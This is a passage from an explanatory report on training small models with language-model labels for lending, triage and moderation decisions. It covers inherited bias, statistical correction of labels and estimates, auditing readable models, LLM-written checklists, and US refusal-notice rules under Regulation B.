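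*Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to triage records, using tables of health data. The teachers were pre-trained on many tables and predict new cases from a set of labelled examples. The students, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks, learned from a mixture of the teachers' probabilities and the real outcomes. The table shows the gap in error rates between groups, in percentage points, averaged over eight datasets and four traits.

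| Teacher | Teacher's gap | Tree student | Neural student |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LimiX | 14.4 | 12.5 | 18.7 |
| TabPFN 2.6 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| TabICL 2 | 16.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 |
| TabDPT | 15.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| Orion-MSP 1.5 | 20.2 | 17.3 | 21.6 |

Tree students narrowed the gap in errors between groups for four of the five teachers, while neural students widened it for four. Both kinds of student narrowed the gap in how often each group received a positive prediction, and the neural students narrowed it more. An auditor who looked only at these rates would therefore have preferred the neural students, even though their errors were less evenly shared. The neural students were also much less accurate, with an AUC of about 0.78 compared with 0.86 for the trees. Some of the datasets had only a few hundred patients, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

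Bias can grow when a model writes the training cases as well as the labels. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies under prompts designed to introduce various kinds of gender bias. They mixed these with real biographies and trained the same model on the mixture. The model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's, whether the synthetic share was 5% or 50%. Its salary recommendations rose for both men and women, but more for men. Over repeated rounds of this training, the bias grew and performance eventually fell for the favoured group too.

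Those prompts exaggerated the bias, and the student was a language model that was already biased. A team that uses neutral prompts to label real cases should see a weaker effect. But even biographies from a prompt with no gender cues produced large disparities in the hiring test, so removing group labels from the prompt did not make the data neutral.

### Why bias shrinks in some cases and grows in others

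The studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Khosravi and colleagues compared a language model's labels with those of an older program, while Pangakis and Wolken compared them with human labels. The same labels could be less biased than the program's but more biased than human ones. A lender that replaces a biased scoring rule with a language model's labels may therefore reduce bias, but still end up with more than if it had used repayment records.

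The direction of the change depends largely on whether the teacher is fairer than the student would be without it. The biased face classifier made a fair student less fair, while the fairer toxicity classifier made its student fairer. If a labelling model treats two groups differently on the reference set, the deployer should expect a small model trained on its labels to move towards that difference.

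How much of the labelling model's bias the small model inherits depends on whether its inputs include the features behind the labelling model's errors, as in the earlier loan example. The small model can easily learn mistakes tied to a cue such as a question mark. Scattered mistakes tend to average out, which may explain the accuracy gains reported by Horych and colleagues. Lu and Smith's poor results on rare classes suggest that small groups are most at risk from both inherited and new errors.

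A final check against human labels can change the result again. In the homelessness study, the researchers used this check to choose thresholds that removed the excess from the totals. But a single threshold cannot correct a bias against one group.

None of these studies follows loan or triage records from a language model's decisions to a small model's errors in each group. The health-data study has suitable records but did not use a language model as the teacher, and the X-ray study used one only to extract conclusions that radiologists had already reached. Each deployer therefore still needs to measure how large the effect is in lending or triage.

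A lender with several thousand completed loans could run the missing experiment. It would have the labelling model judge most of the files without seeing the outcomes. It would then train one small model on those verdicts and another of the same design on whether those loans were repaid. Testing all three models on the remaining loans, group by group, would show how much bias the verdicts add. The result would apply only to the kinds of applicant the lender had already lent to. A hospital could do the same with complaints that several clinicians had labelled independently, but it would need many more cases because so few patients are urgent.

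## Correcting the labels and the small model

When a test shows a gap between groups, the deployer can change the files before labelling, the labels, the small model's training, or the way scores become decisions.

### Removing cues before labelling

Deleting names, ethnicity and other irrelevant details from the files is more dependable than instructing the language model to avoid bias, but it fails when the remaining details reveal the same trait. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, removed race and sex from the records of American defendants, then had language models estimate both the chance of reoffending and the person's race. A simple classifier using these estimates could tell Black from White defendants with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

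Detailed labels can also carry the trait. In a test on short biographies, the probabilities that a language model gave to 28 occupations predicted the person's sex with 88% accuracy. Bias does not explain all of this, because the biographies contained pronouns and some occupations employ far more men than women. A single yes-or-no label carries much less information. But if a deployer removes sex from the small model's features and trains it on detailed soft labels, the labels may still give the model information about sex.

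### Replacing doubtful labels

Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing which machine labels to replace with human ones. The first was to replace the labels for which Qwen2.5's class probabilities showed the most uncertainty. The second was to label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and replace the labels that changed. The table shows the small model's accuracy after using each method.

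| Task | Qwen labels | Least certain replaced | Changed labels replaced | All human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Product categories | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| Political manifestos | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Toxic tweets | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

Replacing the least certain labels barely improved accuracy, while replacing the labels that changed recovered 57% to 84% of the lost accuracy. Replacing the changed labels also raised the share of manifesto predictions that stayed the same across five training runs from 30% to 82%, the same as with human labels. Lu and Smith conclude that neither repair makes training stable, but their results for the second repair support this only on toxic tweets.

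The second repair uses five prompts, so it needs five times as many calls to the labelling model. The comparison may also make this repair look better than it is, because more labels may have changed between prompts than the researchers replaced in the other test.

Farr and colleagues had more success using confidence to choose which labels to correct. In *RED-CT*, experts relabelled the 10% of texts for which the labelling model's two most likely answers were closest in probability, and the small model learned from soft labels. Across the eight tests, the average F1 score of the largest of their small models rose from 0.53 with uncorrected labels to 0.59, slightly above the labelling models' 0.58. With a random 10% relabelled and no soft labels, it reached 0.56.

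Choosing texts by confidence explains little of that gain. The researchers tested it separately from soft labels on one task, judging whether a tweet supports or opposes a topic. Compared with random choice, it scored an average of 1.2 points higher with GPT-3.5's labels but 1.1 points lower with those of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. At first, most of the expert labels went to a single class that the labelling model kept getting wrong, which distorted the training. Taking the least certain 10% of each class instead greatly improved the results on the affected tasks.

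A model's confidence is a poor guide to systematic error because the model can be confident when it applies a mistaken rule. In the two-group loan example, the labelling model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% in group B. Among 10,000 applicants, the higher rate means 300 extra wrong refusals in group B. If the model is confident about all 300, experts who check its 1,000 least certain verdicts will find none of them, while experts who check 1,000 random verdicts will find about 30. Changing the prompt will reveal the rest only if the new wording changes how the model applies the mistaken rule.

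Even the random check leaves about 270 of those labels wrong. It is mainly useful for showing how often the labelling model errs in each group. The deployer can use those error rates to correct what the small model learns from all 10,000 labels.

### Building error rates into training

Adriaensen and colleagues do this by adding a step between the small model's score and the training label. Let s be the small model's estimate that an applicant is creditworthy, r the labelling model's wrong refusal rate for the applicant's group, and w its wrong approval rate. The chance that the labelling model approves the applicant is then

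q = (1 − r)s + w(1 − s)

Training compares q with the label, so if r and w are right, s approaches the true probability instead of the labelling model's approval rate. After training, the lender drops the extra step and uses s.

In the version of the loan example where the small model sees only a neighbourhood flag, it approved 80% of group A and 20% of group B at a threshold of 0.55, although both groups were equally creditworthy. With the extra step, r is 0.1 for group A and 0.2 for group B, and w is 0.1 for both. A score of 0.6 for everyone now accounts for the labelling model's approval rates of 58% for group A and 52% for group B. The small model therefore gives flagged and unflagged applicants the same score, and the 60-point gap disappears. The lender needs to know the group of each applicant in the training data, but not the groups of new applicants.

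Adriaensen and colleagues tested the method on records of 856 students, which included both real exam results and human predictions biased against male students. They trained a classifier on the biased predictions and corrected for known error rates. It matched the real results better than three rival methods did, though not as well as a classifier trained on the real results. When they scored every method against the biased predictions instead, the rivals appeared better.

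Some of the rival methods bring the groups' approval rates closer together. One relabels borderline cases, changing some refusals in the disadvantaged group to approvals and some approvals in the other group to refusals. In simulations where the groups really differed, these methods removed the real difference along with the bias, while the correction for error rates kept the real difference.

The correction needs roughly the right rates, although small mistakes in them did little harm in the simulations. It also assumes that one pair of rates fits a whole group. If the labelling model is harshest on self-employed applicants in group B, the method will correct too little for them and too much for the rest of the group. In a test on photographs where labelling errors were linked to three attributes, correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for one.

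### Adjusting decisions for each group

A deployer that cannot retrain the small model can change how it uses the model's scores, which researchers call post-processing. The simplest form is a separate threshold for each group. When the small model in the loan example takes group and repayment probability p as inputs, its scores are 0.1 + 0.8p for group A and 0.1 + 0.7p for group B. With thresholds of 0.5 for group A and 0.45 for group B, the deployer approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying.

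Using a different threshold for each group may itself be unlawful discrimination, because the decision then depends on the applicant's group. With these thresholds, an applicant who scores 0.47 gets a loan if they are in group B but not if they are in group A. The lender can reply that applicants with this score have a 53% chance of repaying in group B and 46% in group A, so a single threshold would favour the riskier applicant. The reply is statistically sound, but the thresholds may still break a law that forbids any use of group membership.

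It is safer to use group membership only during training, as in the neighbourhood example. Adriaensen and colleagues leave the trait out of the small model's inputs when they assume the groups are equally creditworthy, but keep it in when they don't. A lender in the second situation could still leave it out, though the model would probably be less accurate.

Xian and colleagues developed a method for deployers who have no record of a person's group, and tested it with GPT-4o and three open models. A language model reads a file that does not state race or sex and estimates the probability of each combination of outcome and group, such as "high income and female". A small classifier then learns from these estimates and from correctly labelled cases, under a fairness rule such as equal false refusal rates. On American census data with fewer than 1,000 labelled cases, the method gave a better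 balance of accuracy and fairness than training on the original 97 features, because the classifier had only four numbers per case to learn from. With more labelled cases, the original features worked better.

This method may not resolve the legal objection, because the system guesses each person's race or sex and uses the guess. Leaving the guesses out usually made the results worse. The deployer also has to call the language model for every decision, which removes much of the reason for having a small model.

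### Correcting estimated rates

Sometimes a deployer needs to know only a rate, such as the share of applicants in group B who are creditworthy. Counting the labelling model's verdicts gives a precise but biased answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct it with a small random sample labelled by experts:

corrected rate = machine rate in all cases − (machine rate in the sample − expert rate in the sample)

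Suppose the labelling model has judged 50,000 applicants from group B and approved 52%. Experts label a random 500 of them and find 60% creditworthy, while the model approved 52% of the same 500. The corrected rate is 52 − (52 − 60) = 60%. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(v/n + u/N)

where v is the variance of the difference between the machine and expert labels, u is the variance of the machine labels, and n and N are the numbers of expert and machine labels. Here the margin is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the expert labels alone. Without the machine labels, the deployer would need about 770 expert labels to do as well.

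If the machine labels are poor, this correction can be less precise than using the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids the problem by giving the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) sets the weight to the covariance of the machine and expert labels divided by the variance of the machine labels, and keeps it between 0 and 1. In the example, the weight is 0.67 and the margin falls to 3.1 points.

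Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a related method called design-based supervised learning, which also works for comparing groups or fitting a regression. It replaces every label with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the expert's label, Y is the expert's label (1 for yes, 0 for no), R is 1 if an expert labelled the case and 0 if not, and π is the case's chance of entering the expert sample. The deployer must know π, which must be above zero for every case.

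These methods cannot repair individual decisions. Suppose g is 0.52 and experts label one file in 100. A file that no expert reads keeps the value 0.52, one that an expert approves gets 48.52, and one that an expert refuses gets −51.48. These values average out to the right rate over many files, but none of them can be used to decide one person's case. A lender can therefore learn that its labelling model refuses too many people in group B without learning which ones.

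The correction matters even when the labels look accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. On real texts, a model that classified toxicity correctly 57% of the time produced an estimate of the share of toxic texts that was off by 35 percentage points. A correction based on 100 expert labels removed this bias, but the corrected estimate was hardly more precise than one based on those 100 labels alone.

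More complicated analyses need more expert labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on regressions and found them unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that number, both usually beat expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning was the more accurate of the two on average, but it did worse than expert labels alone on a set of texts about misinformation.

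Machine labels may add little when there are many expert labels. Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 human labels alone gave the best balance between finding false differences and missing real ones. Adding machine labels without correction was much worse, with a 30–38% risk of finding a difference that did not exist.

All these methods treat the expert labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, allow for mistakes in those labels. Two people label each sampled case, and a senior expert decides the final label for a random share of the cases, including some on which the two agree. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using only the senior expert's labels.

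### Reviewers who see the verdict first

Expert labels can correct the labelling model only if the experts judge independently. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose many more of its labels, even when the tool marked them as AI-generated. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the tool highlighted them in advance. This agreement partly reflected the shared suggestions, so it was weaker evidence of reliable labels than agreement between reviewers normally is.

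The suggestions also changed the totals. Out of about 200 quotations, workers found 4 in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they had them. The same effect would bias a statistical correction. If the experts in the example above saw the labelling model's verdicts and accepted half of its errors, they would find 56% of group B creditworthy instead of 60%, and the corrected rate would also be 56%.

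Reviewers can still benefit from seeing the labelling model's verdict after making their own judgment. In *WhoSaidIt*, this revealed cases that the human annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. A deployer should save the reviewer's answers from before and after seeing the verdict, using the first to measure the labelling model's errors and the second, where it is better, to improve the training labels.

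### Spending 1,000 expert labels

Suppose the lender in the loan example has 20,000 machine-labelled files, no repayment records and enough money for 1,000 expert labels. It knows each applicant's group but not the labelling model's error rates. A reasonable plan is to use 400 of the expert labels for the repair and 600 for a final test.

| Files to label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repair: approved by the labelling model | 100 | 100 |
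| Repair: refused by the labelling model | 100 | 100 |
| Test: approved by the repaired small model | 100 | 100 |
| Test: refused by the repaired small model | 200 | 200 |

The lender draws files at random within each cell and weights the results by the number of files each cell represents. With the first 400 labels, it can estimate each group's wrong refusal and wrong approval rates to within about 4 to 7 percentage points, and it has about an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap in wrong refusals.

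The lender should build the error rates estimated from these 400 labels into training, because using the labels only to replace machine labels would fix about 54 of the 2,600 wrong ones. An applicant from group B currently needs a 57% chance of repaying to get a loan, compared with 50% in group A. The correction would probably lower group B's threshold to between 45% and 55%. It should therefore remove much of the bias, but it could overcorrect or achieve little, so the lender has to test it.

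The test gets more labels because a failed repair that nobody notices would affect every later applicant. It includes more refused files because all the wrong refusals are among them. The approved files are still necessary for estimating the total number of creditworthy applicants. If error rates stay in the same range, this sample has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 7 percentage points, while a simple random sample of 300 people per group would have the same chance only if the gap were about 10 points. The experts should receive the files in mixed order, without either model's verdict.

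The lender could instead use all 1,000 labels for both purposes, by estimating the error rates on four-fifths of them, testing on the rest, and repeating this until each fifth has been used for testing. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows that reusing labels in a similar way gives more precise estimates than splitting them in half. But the lender would be testing five versions of the small model, none of which is exactly the one it will use, so a separate test of the final version is safer.

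If the test still shows a gap, the lender should have people who can't see the model's output decide the applications it would refuse, and use their decisions as new labels for the next repair. The lender should not keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same 600 files, because it might pass by chance.

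## What an auditor can and cannot learn from the small model

After repairing its small model, the lender may have to show it to an outside auditor. If the model is a logistic regression, the auditor can work out exactly how it reached any decision. But the auditor needs evidence from outside the model to judge whether the decision was sound.

### What makes a small model easier to check

An auditor can split a logistic regression's score into a contribution from each feature, which nobody can do with a large language model's verdict. The regression adds the contributions to a constant and converts the total into a score. Suppose the constant is 0.40, and an applicant gains 0.90 for income but loses 1.00 for debts and 0.17 for living in a flagged neighbourhood. The total is 0.13, which gives a score of 0.53. With a decision threshold of 0.55, the lender refuses the loan. Without the neighbourhood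 penalty, the total would be 0.30 and the score 0.57, so the same person would get the loan.

The small model also gives the same file the same score every time, and an auditor can test it quickly. At the speed Luccioli and colleagues measured for a gradient-boosted ensemble, scoring a million cases takes about 2.5 seconds once the features are ready. A language model that needs two seconds per call would take 23 days to score them one at a time.

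An auditor can learn something from a list of the model's features alone. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) collected the features named in the abstracts of 596 decision-tree studies and compared them with 13 European and American privacy laws, without needing access to any of the models. Of the 1,749 features they found, 278 were health data.

The best-known argument for readable models comes from Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). People often explain an opaque model by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. Rudin points out that this explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. A readable model avoids this problem because the model itself is the explanation.

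Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, three simple rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Short rules also give people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

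Later work suggests that readable models often predict slightly less well. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 real datasets. Opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a model that adds up one curve per feature and 0.883 for a linear model. They attribute the gap between the first two to combinations of features, which a sum of separate curves cannot express. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average.

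A small model is not always readable. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) counts the conditions, such as "blood pressure above 140", that a reviewer would have to read to check a whole model. The table shows averages over 12 datasets, most of them medical. RuleFit extracts a short list of if-then rules from a tree ensemble. RPTE, Krishnamoorthy's own method, allows each original variable to appear in only one tree.

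| Model | Conditions to read | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| XGBoost, a gradient-boosted ensemble | 1,773 | 0.838 |
| Random forest | 8,759 | 0.837 |
| RuleFit | 78 | 0.831 |
| RPTE | 72 | 0.830 |

A lender that chooses XGBoost for a slightly higher AUC therefore gives its auditor about 25 times as much to read. The number of conditions doesn't measure how hard each one is to understand. According to *No silver bullet*, even a single decision tree can mislead a reader, because the path to a decision may include many conditions that didn't affect it. For example, a path might test age, income and debts when the debts alone would have led to a refusal. Software can find the conditions that mattered, and can do so quickly for decision trees.

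### Reasons that are true only of the copy

Rudin argues for using a readable model to make decisions, but warns against treating one as an explanation of another model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that its model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only the other two. A small model trained on a language model's verdicts imitates that model in the same way. Its weights explain the lender's decisions exactly, but the language model may have relied on different features to reach its verdicts.

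Suppose the lender tells a courier that irregular income lowered their score. The statement is true of the small model, which learned the penalty from the labelling model's verdicts. Those verdicts may reflect a real link between irregular income and default, or a mistaken assumption about gig work, and the small model's weight on irregular income would look the same in both cases. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* treats the ability to question the logic of a decision as the difference between accountability and merely providing information. The lender can provide the weight, but needs repayment records or a credit expert's argument to justify it.

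The labelling model's explanation of a decision is weak evidence of how it reached that decision. In the mortgage tests by Agarwal and colleagues, one model's explanations included credit history as a reason for refusal, although the files contained no credit history.

Small models that take text as embeddings lose most of their readability, because an auditor cannot interpret a weight on the 212th number of an embedding. Features based on individual words are only somewhat better. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical rule that tests whether the value for "nasal" is at most 0.238. An auditor can still test such a model on millions of cases and compare error rates between groups, but has to treat it much like any other opaque model.

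### An audit of the loan example

In the two-group loan example, the groups are equally creditworthy, but the labelling model refuses creditworthy applicants twice as often in group B as in group A. Suppose the lender leaves group out of the inputs and trains a logistic regression on a financial measure that tracks each applicant's true chance of repaying and on the neighbourhood flag, which is more common in group B. The auditor finds a weight of about −0.17 on the flag.

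The auditor can change the flag in every file, score the files again, and learn that the flag decides the result for about 6% of applicants. This shows the size of the penalty but not whether it is justified. The small model's average score is 0.532 for flagged applicants and 0.568 for the others. An even-handed labelling model would have produced the same averages if 54% of flagged applicants and 58.5% of the others were creditworthy. The auditor would then see much the same weight on the flag, but it would reflect a real difference in risk.

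Repayment records can separate these two explanations, provided that the auditor compares borrowers with similar finances. If the lender has already been using the small model, flagged applicants have had to meet a higher standard to get a loan. As a result, 81% of flagged borrowers and 79% of the others would repay, although the two kinds of neighbourhood are equally creditworthy overall. The difference disappears when the auditor compares people with similar finances, which shows that the penalty is an error. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 4.5 points, the auditor would need roughly 1,200 to 1,900 completed loans from each kind of neighbourhood. The records would not show where the error came from or cover refused applicants.

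To find the source of the negative weight on the neighbourhood flag, the auditor can run matched-pair tests on the labelling model. Suppose that model reacts to applicants' names, which reveal their group, and ignores where they live. Changing the names in the files would then produce a gap of 6 percentage points in approvals, while changing the neighbourhood would produce none. About 220 pairs would be enough to detect the gap if a tenth of the verdicts change. These results would show that the flag had a negative weight because it stood in for group, not because the labelling model was biased against the neighbourhood. The tests require the original labelling model and prompt, so the lender should keep the prompt and the labelled files, and run the tests before the vendor retires the model.

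Retraining the small model without the flag shows how much of the gap between the groups depends on it. Here, the gap in approval rates would fall from 3.6 percentage points to zero, because the only other feature is unrelated to group. In real data, the retrained model might still apply part of the penalty through other features, such as the applicant's bank branch, and the remaining gap would show how much. Retraining cannot show whether the flag was a fair predictor of repayment. Agreement with the labelling model would normally fall whether or not the flag was a fair predictor, so a fall is no reason to keep it.

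Without any of this evidence, the auditor can report how large the penalty is and whom it affects. The auditor cannot tell whether it is an error, what caused it or whether deleting the flag would remove the gap. The lender would then have no evidence to justify the flag, and removing it would be the safer choice.

### Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps

Very different models can fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that this makes it possible to find fairer and more readable models. A lender can train a few hundred small models with different features and settings, keep those whose accuracy is within, say, one percentage point of the best, and choose the one with the smallest gap in false refusal rates. It should then test that model on new cases, since its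 gap may be small partly by chance.

The search will favour models that copy the labelling model's mistakes if the lender measures accuracy against that model's labels. In the loan example, a model that made no mistakes would agree with the biased labels only 87% of the time, so the search would discard it in favour of a close copy of the labelling model. Of the applicants the labelling model approved, the perfect model would refuse 6.9% in group A and 7.7% in group B, so it would even look slightly unfair when measured against those labels.

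In more realistic cases, the effect can be much smaller. The table compares three versions of the small model from the loan example, at a threshold of 0.55. Each uses the applicant's chance of repaying, with or without one other feature.

| Other feature | Agreement with the labels | Correct about repayment | Gap in approval rate (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group | 65.12% | 69.73% | 10.0 |
| Flag | 65.04% | 69.90% | 3.6 |
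| None | 65.00% | 70.00% | 0.0 |

The percentages are low because repayment is uncertain for most applicants. The most biased version scores highest against the labels and lowest against actual repayment. The differences are so small that a lender willing to give up one percentage point of agreement with the labels could still choose the fairest version. If the labels were more biased, the lender would have to give up more than one point to do so.

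The lender should therefore measure accuracy on its reference set, although the size of that set limits how small a difference between models it can detect. If two models disagree on 10% of cases, the lender needs about 8,000 reference cases for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy. With 1,000 cases, it can reliably detect only differences of about three points or more. Many models will look equally accurate, which gives the lender more to choose from, but some will be slightly less accurate than they appear.

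### Questions and checklists written by a language model

In the methods described so far, the labelling model gives a verdict and its reasoning is lost. A language model can instead write the questions or rules, so that people can read the basis of each decision. Three recent methods do this, and all use known outcomes or existing labels to decide which questions to keep.

Grari and colleagues' method, the Agentic Classification Tree, builds a decision tree in which every branch is a yes-or-no question in plain language. At each branch, a language model answers a draft question for every training case, which splits the cases into two groups. The program measures how mixed each group is with the Gini impurity, which for two classes is

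1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the share of one class. It is 0 when all the cases belong to one class and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. The language model then compares the correctly and incorrectly sorted cases and rewrites the question. After 10 or 20 rounds, the program keeps the version that gave the least mixed groups and repeats the process within each group.

The table shows accuracy on five tasks. The first two columns are averages over four small language models, and the second column gives the better of two settings of the method. RuleFit used word frequencies.

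| Task | Language model asked directly | Tree of questions | RuleFit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tuberculosis from symptoms | 62.3% | 72.8% | 80.2% |
| Spam | 89.4% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Attempts to bypass chatbot safety rules | 84.5% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| Bank customers likely to leave | 49.8% | 65.2% | 63.0% |
| Film reviews | 94.1% | 95.1% | 75.2% |

The tree of questions did better than a direct question on every task, though RuleFit was more accurate on two of them. The tree's advantage is that a doctor can check its questions. Five of the tuberculosis symptoms it used, including coughing up blood and weight loss, also appear in standard medical sources. Two others, shortness of breath and severe pain, do not, so a doctor might want to know why the tree relied on them. But a language model still has to answer roughly three questions for every new case, so the tree loses much of the speed and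 repeatability of a small model.

*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts answers instead of arranging them in a tree. It predicts which start-up founders will build very large companies, which only 1.9% do. GPT-4o-mini read short profiles of successful and unsuccessful founders and wrote 240 questions, which the researchers cut to 62 by removing near-duplicates. The model then answered the questions for 8,204 other founders. The final scorecard typically had eight questions and selected anyone with at least six yes answers.

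About 10% of the selected founders succeeded. A logistic regression that learned a separate weight for each question did no better overall than simple counting. When an investor replaced eight of the generated questions with their own, the success rate rose to about 16%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The researchers repeated the comparison on 5,000 small loans from the crowdfunding site Kiva, predicting which would fail to attract enough lenders. The learned weights did slightly better on the full data, but simple counting did better when failures were rarer. Because the test didn't measure repayment, it gives little guidance for deciding who should get a loan.

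Because the questions are readable, an auditor can spot dubious criteria without any statistics and delete them. One of the generated questions was whether the founder was based in California, and another was about a PhD from a prestigious institution. Both are proxies for wealth or background. The answers are harder to trust, because Griffin and colleagues did not check them against the profiles and the model could not reply that information was missing. A founder whose profile did not mention press coverage could therefore get the same "no" as one who had never received any.

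For medicine, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, developed AgentScore, which produces checklists that a doctor can add up by hand. GPT-5 proposes rules from a description of the data and summary statistics, without seeing individual patient records. Ordinary code tests each rule on patient outcomes and discards those that predict poorly or overlap too much with others. A second language-model agent removes rules that make no medical sense, and a third assembles the checklist. One checklist for the risk of death from cystic fibrosis has four rules:

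| Rule | Points |
|---|---:|
| Lung function at least 15% below its best in five years | 1 |
| Lung function at or below 50% of the expected level | 1 |
| Lung function at or below 30% of the expected level | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |

Two points mean high risk. A reader can see immediately that anyone whose lung function is at or below 30% is high-risk regardless of their other answers, because they meet both the second and third rules.

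On eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore had an average AUC of 0.71, close to logistic regression's 0.72. When the language model wrote a checklist without tests on patient data, the AUC was 0.59. Most of the value therefore came from checking the model's suggestions against outcomes, which a deployer without outcomes or expert labels cannot do. In a survey of 18 clinicians, 81% of judgments favoured using AgentScore's checklists over those from an older method that gives rules different weights, although the researchers had told the clinicians to assume both predicted equally well. AgentScore does not look for differences between groups of patients, so a hospital would still have to compare missed emergencies by group.

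A language model can also write a short program that assigns the labels. For example, the program might mark a chat message as a threat if it contains a phrase from a list. People can read the code and correct a faulty line, and the same code will give the same labels if they run it again years later. But it would miss threats that use none of the listed phrases, and it could penalise a dialect as easily as a labelling model does. A moderation team should test the program with the same dialect pairs before using its labels.

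Readable questions also suit a lender that trains on repayment records and uses a language model only to extract facts, such as whether an applicant's statement mentions a second source of income. A refused applicant could then challenge an answer by pointing to the statement, and an auditor could check the weight given to that answer against the loan records. The auditor should also compare the answers with human readings of the same statements in each group. If the language model reads group B's dialect poorly, it may overlook a second income more often for its members, and the small model would refuse some of them for a clearly stated but false reason.

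## Legal duties in lending, triage and moderation

Laws on lending, health care and online speech place most duties on the organisation that makes a decision or builds the software used to make it. A lender, hospital or platform therefore owes the same duties whether people or a language model wrote the labels used to train its decision model. But machine-written labels can make those duties harder to meet, and regulators can ask how the organisation knows the labels are right.

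### Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Telling the applicant that their score was too low is not enough. The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B in April 2026, but NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a consumer advocacy group's guide, confirms that the rules on refusal notices did not change.

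The lender must give the reasons that actually lowered the score. When a small model makes the decision, those reasons come from its features and weights, not from the labelling model's explanations of other people's files. One way to find them, described in the official commentary on Regulation B, is to compare the applicant with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the threshold. The table applies this method, using invented averages, to the applicant from the earlier audit example, who scored 0.53 when the threshold was 0.55.

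| Feature | Applicant's points | Average just above the threshold | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | +0.90 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| Debts | −1.00 | −0.82 | −0.18 |
| Neighbourhood | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.11 |

If a lender refuses an applicant mainly because of their debts and secondly because of their neighbourhood, the commentary does not let it leave out the neighbourhood as a principal reason because the link to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant. A lender that would be embarrassed to give "neighbourhood" as a reason in a refusal letter has a good reason to remove the feature.

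A lender might instead train a second small model to predict which reasons the labelling model would give. The resulting letters would sound plausible but breach the rule whenever the predicted reasons differed from the features that lowered the score. They could also repeat patterns in the labelling model's output, such as the overuse of "Other" for minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage audit. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis that found a similar pattern among human lenders. In confidential mortgage data from 2018 to 2021, applicants of colour were more likely than comparable White applicants to be refused with "Other" as the stated reason.

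In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular explaining that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It also withdrew a circular warning lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form when the real reason was different (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation it explained, so a lender whose model relies on text embeddings must still give a specific and accurate reason, and may be unable to.

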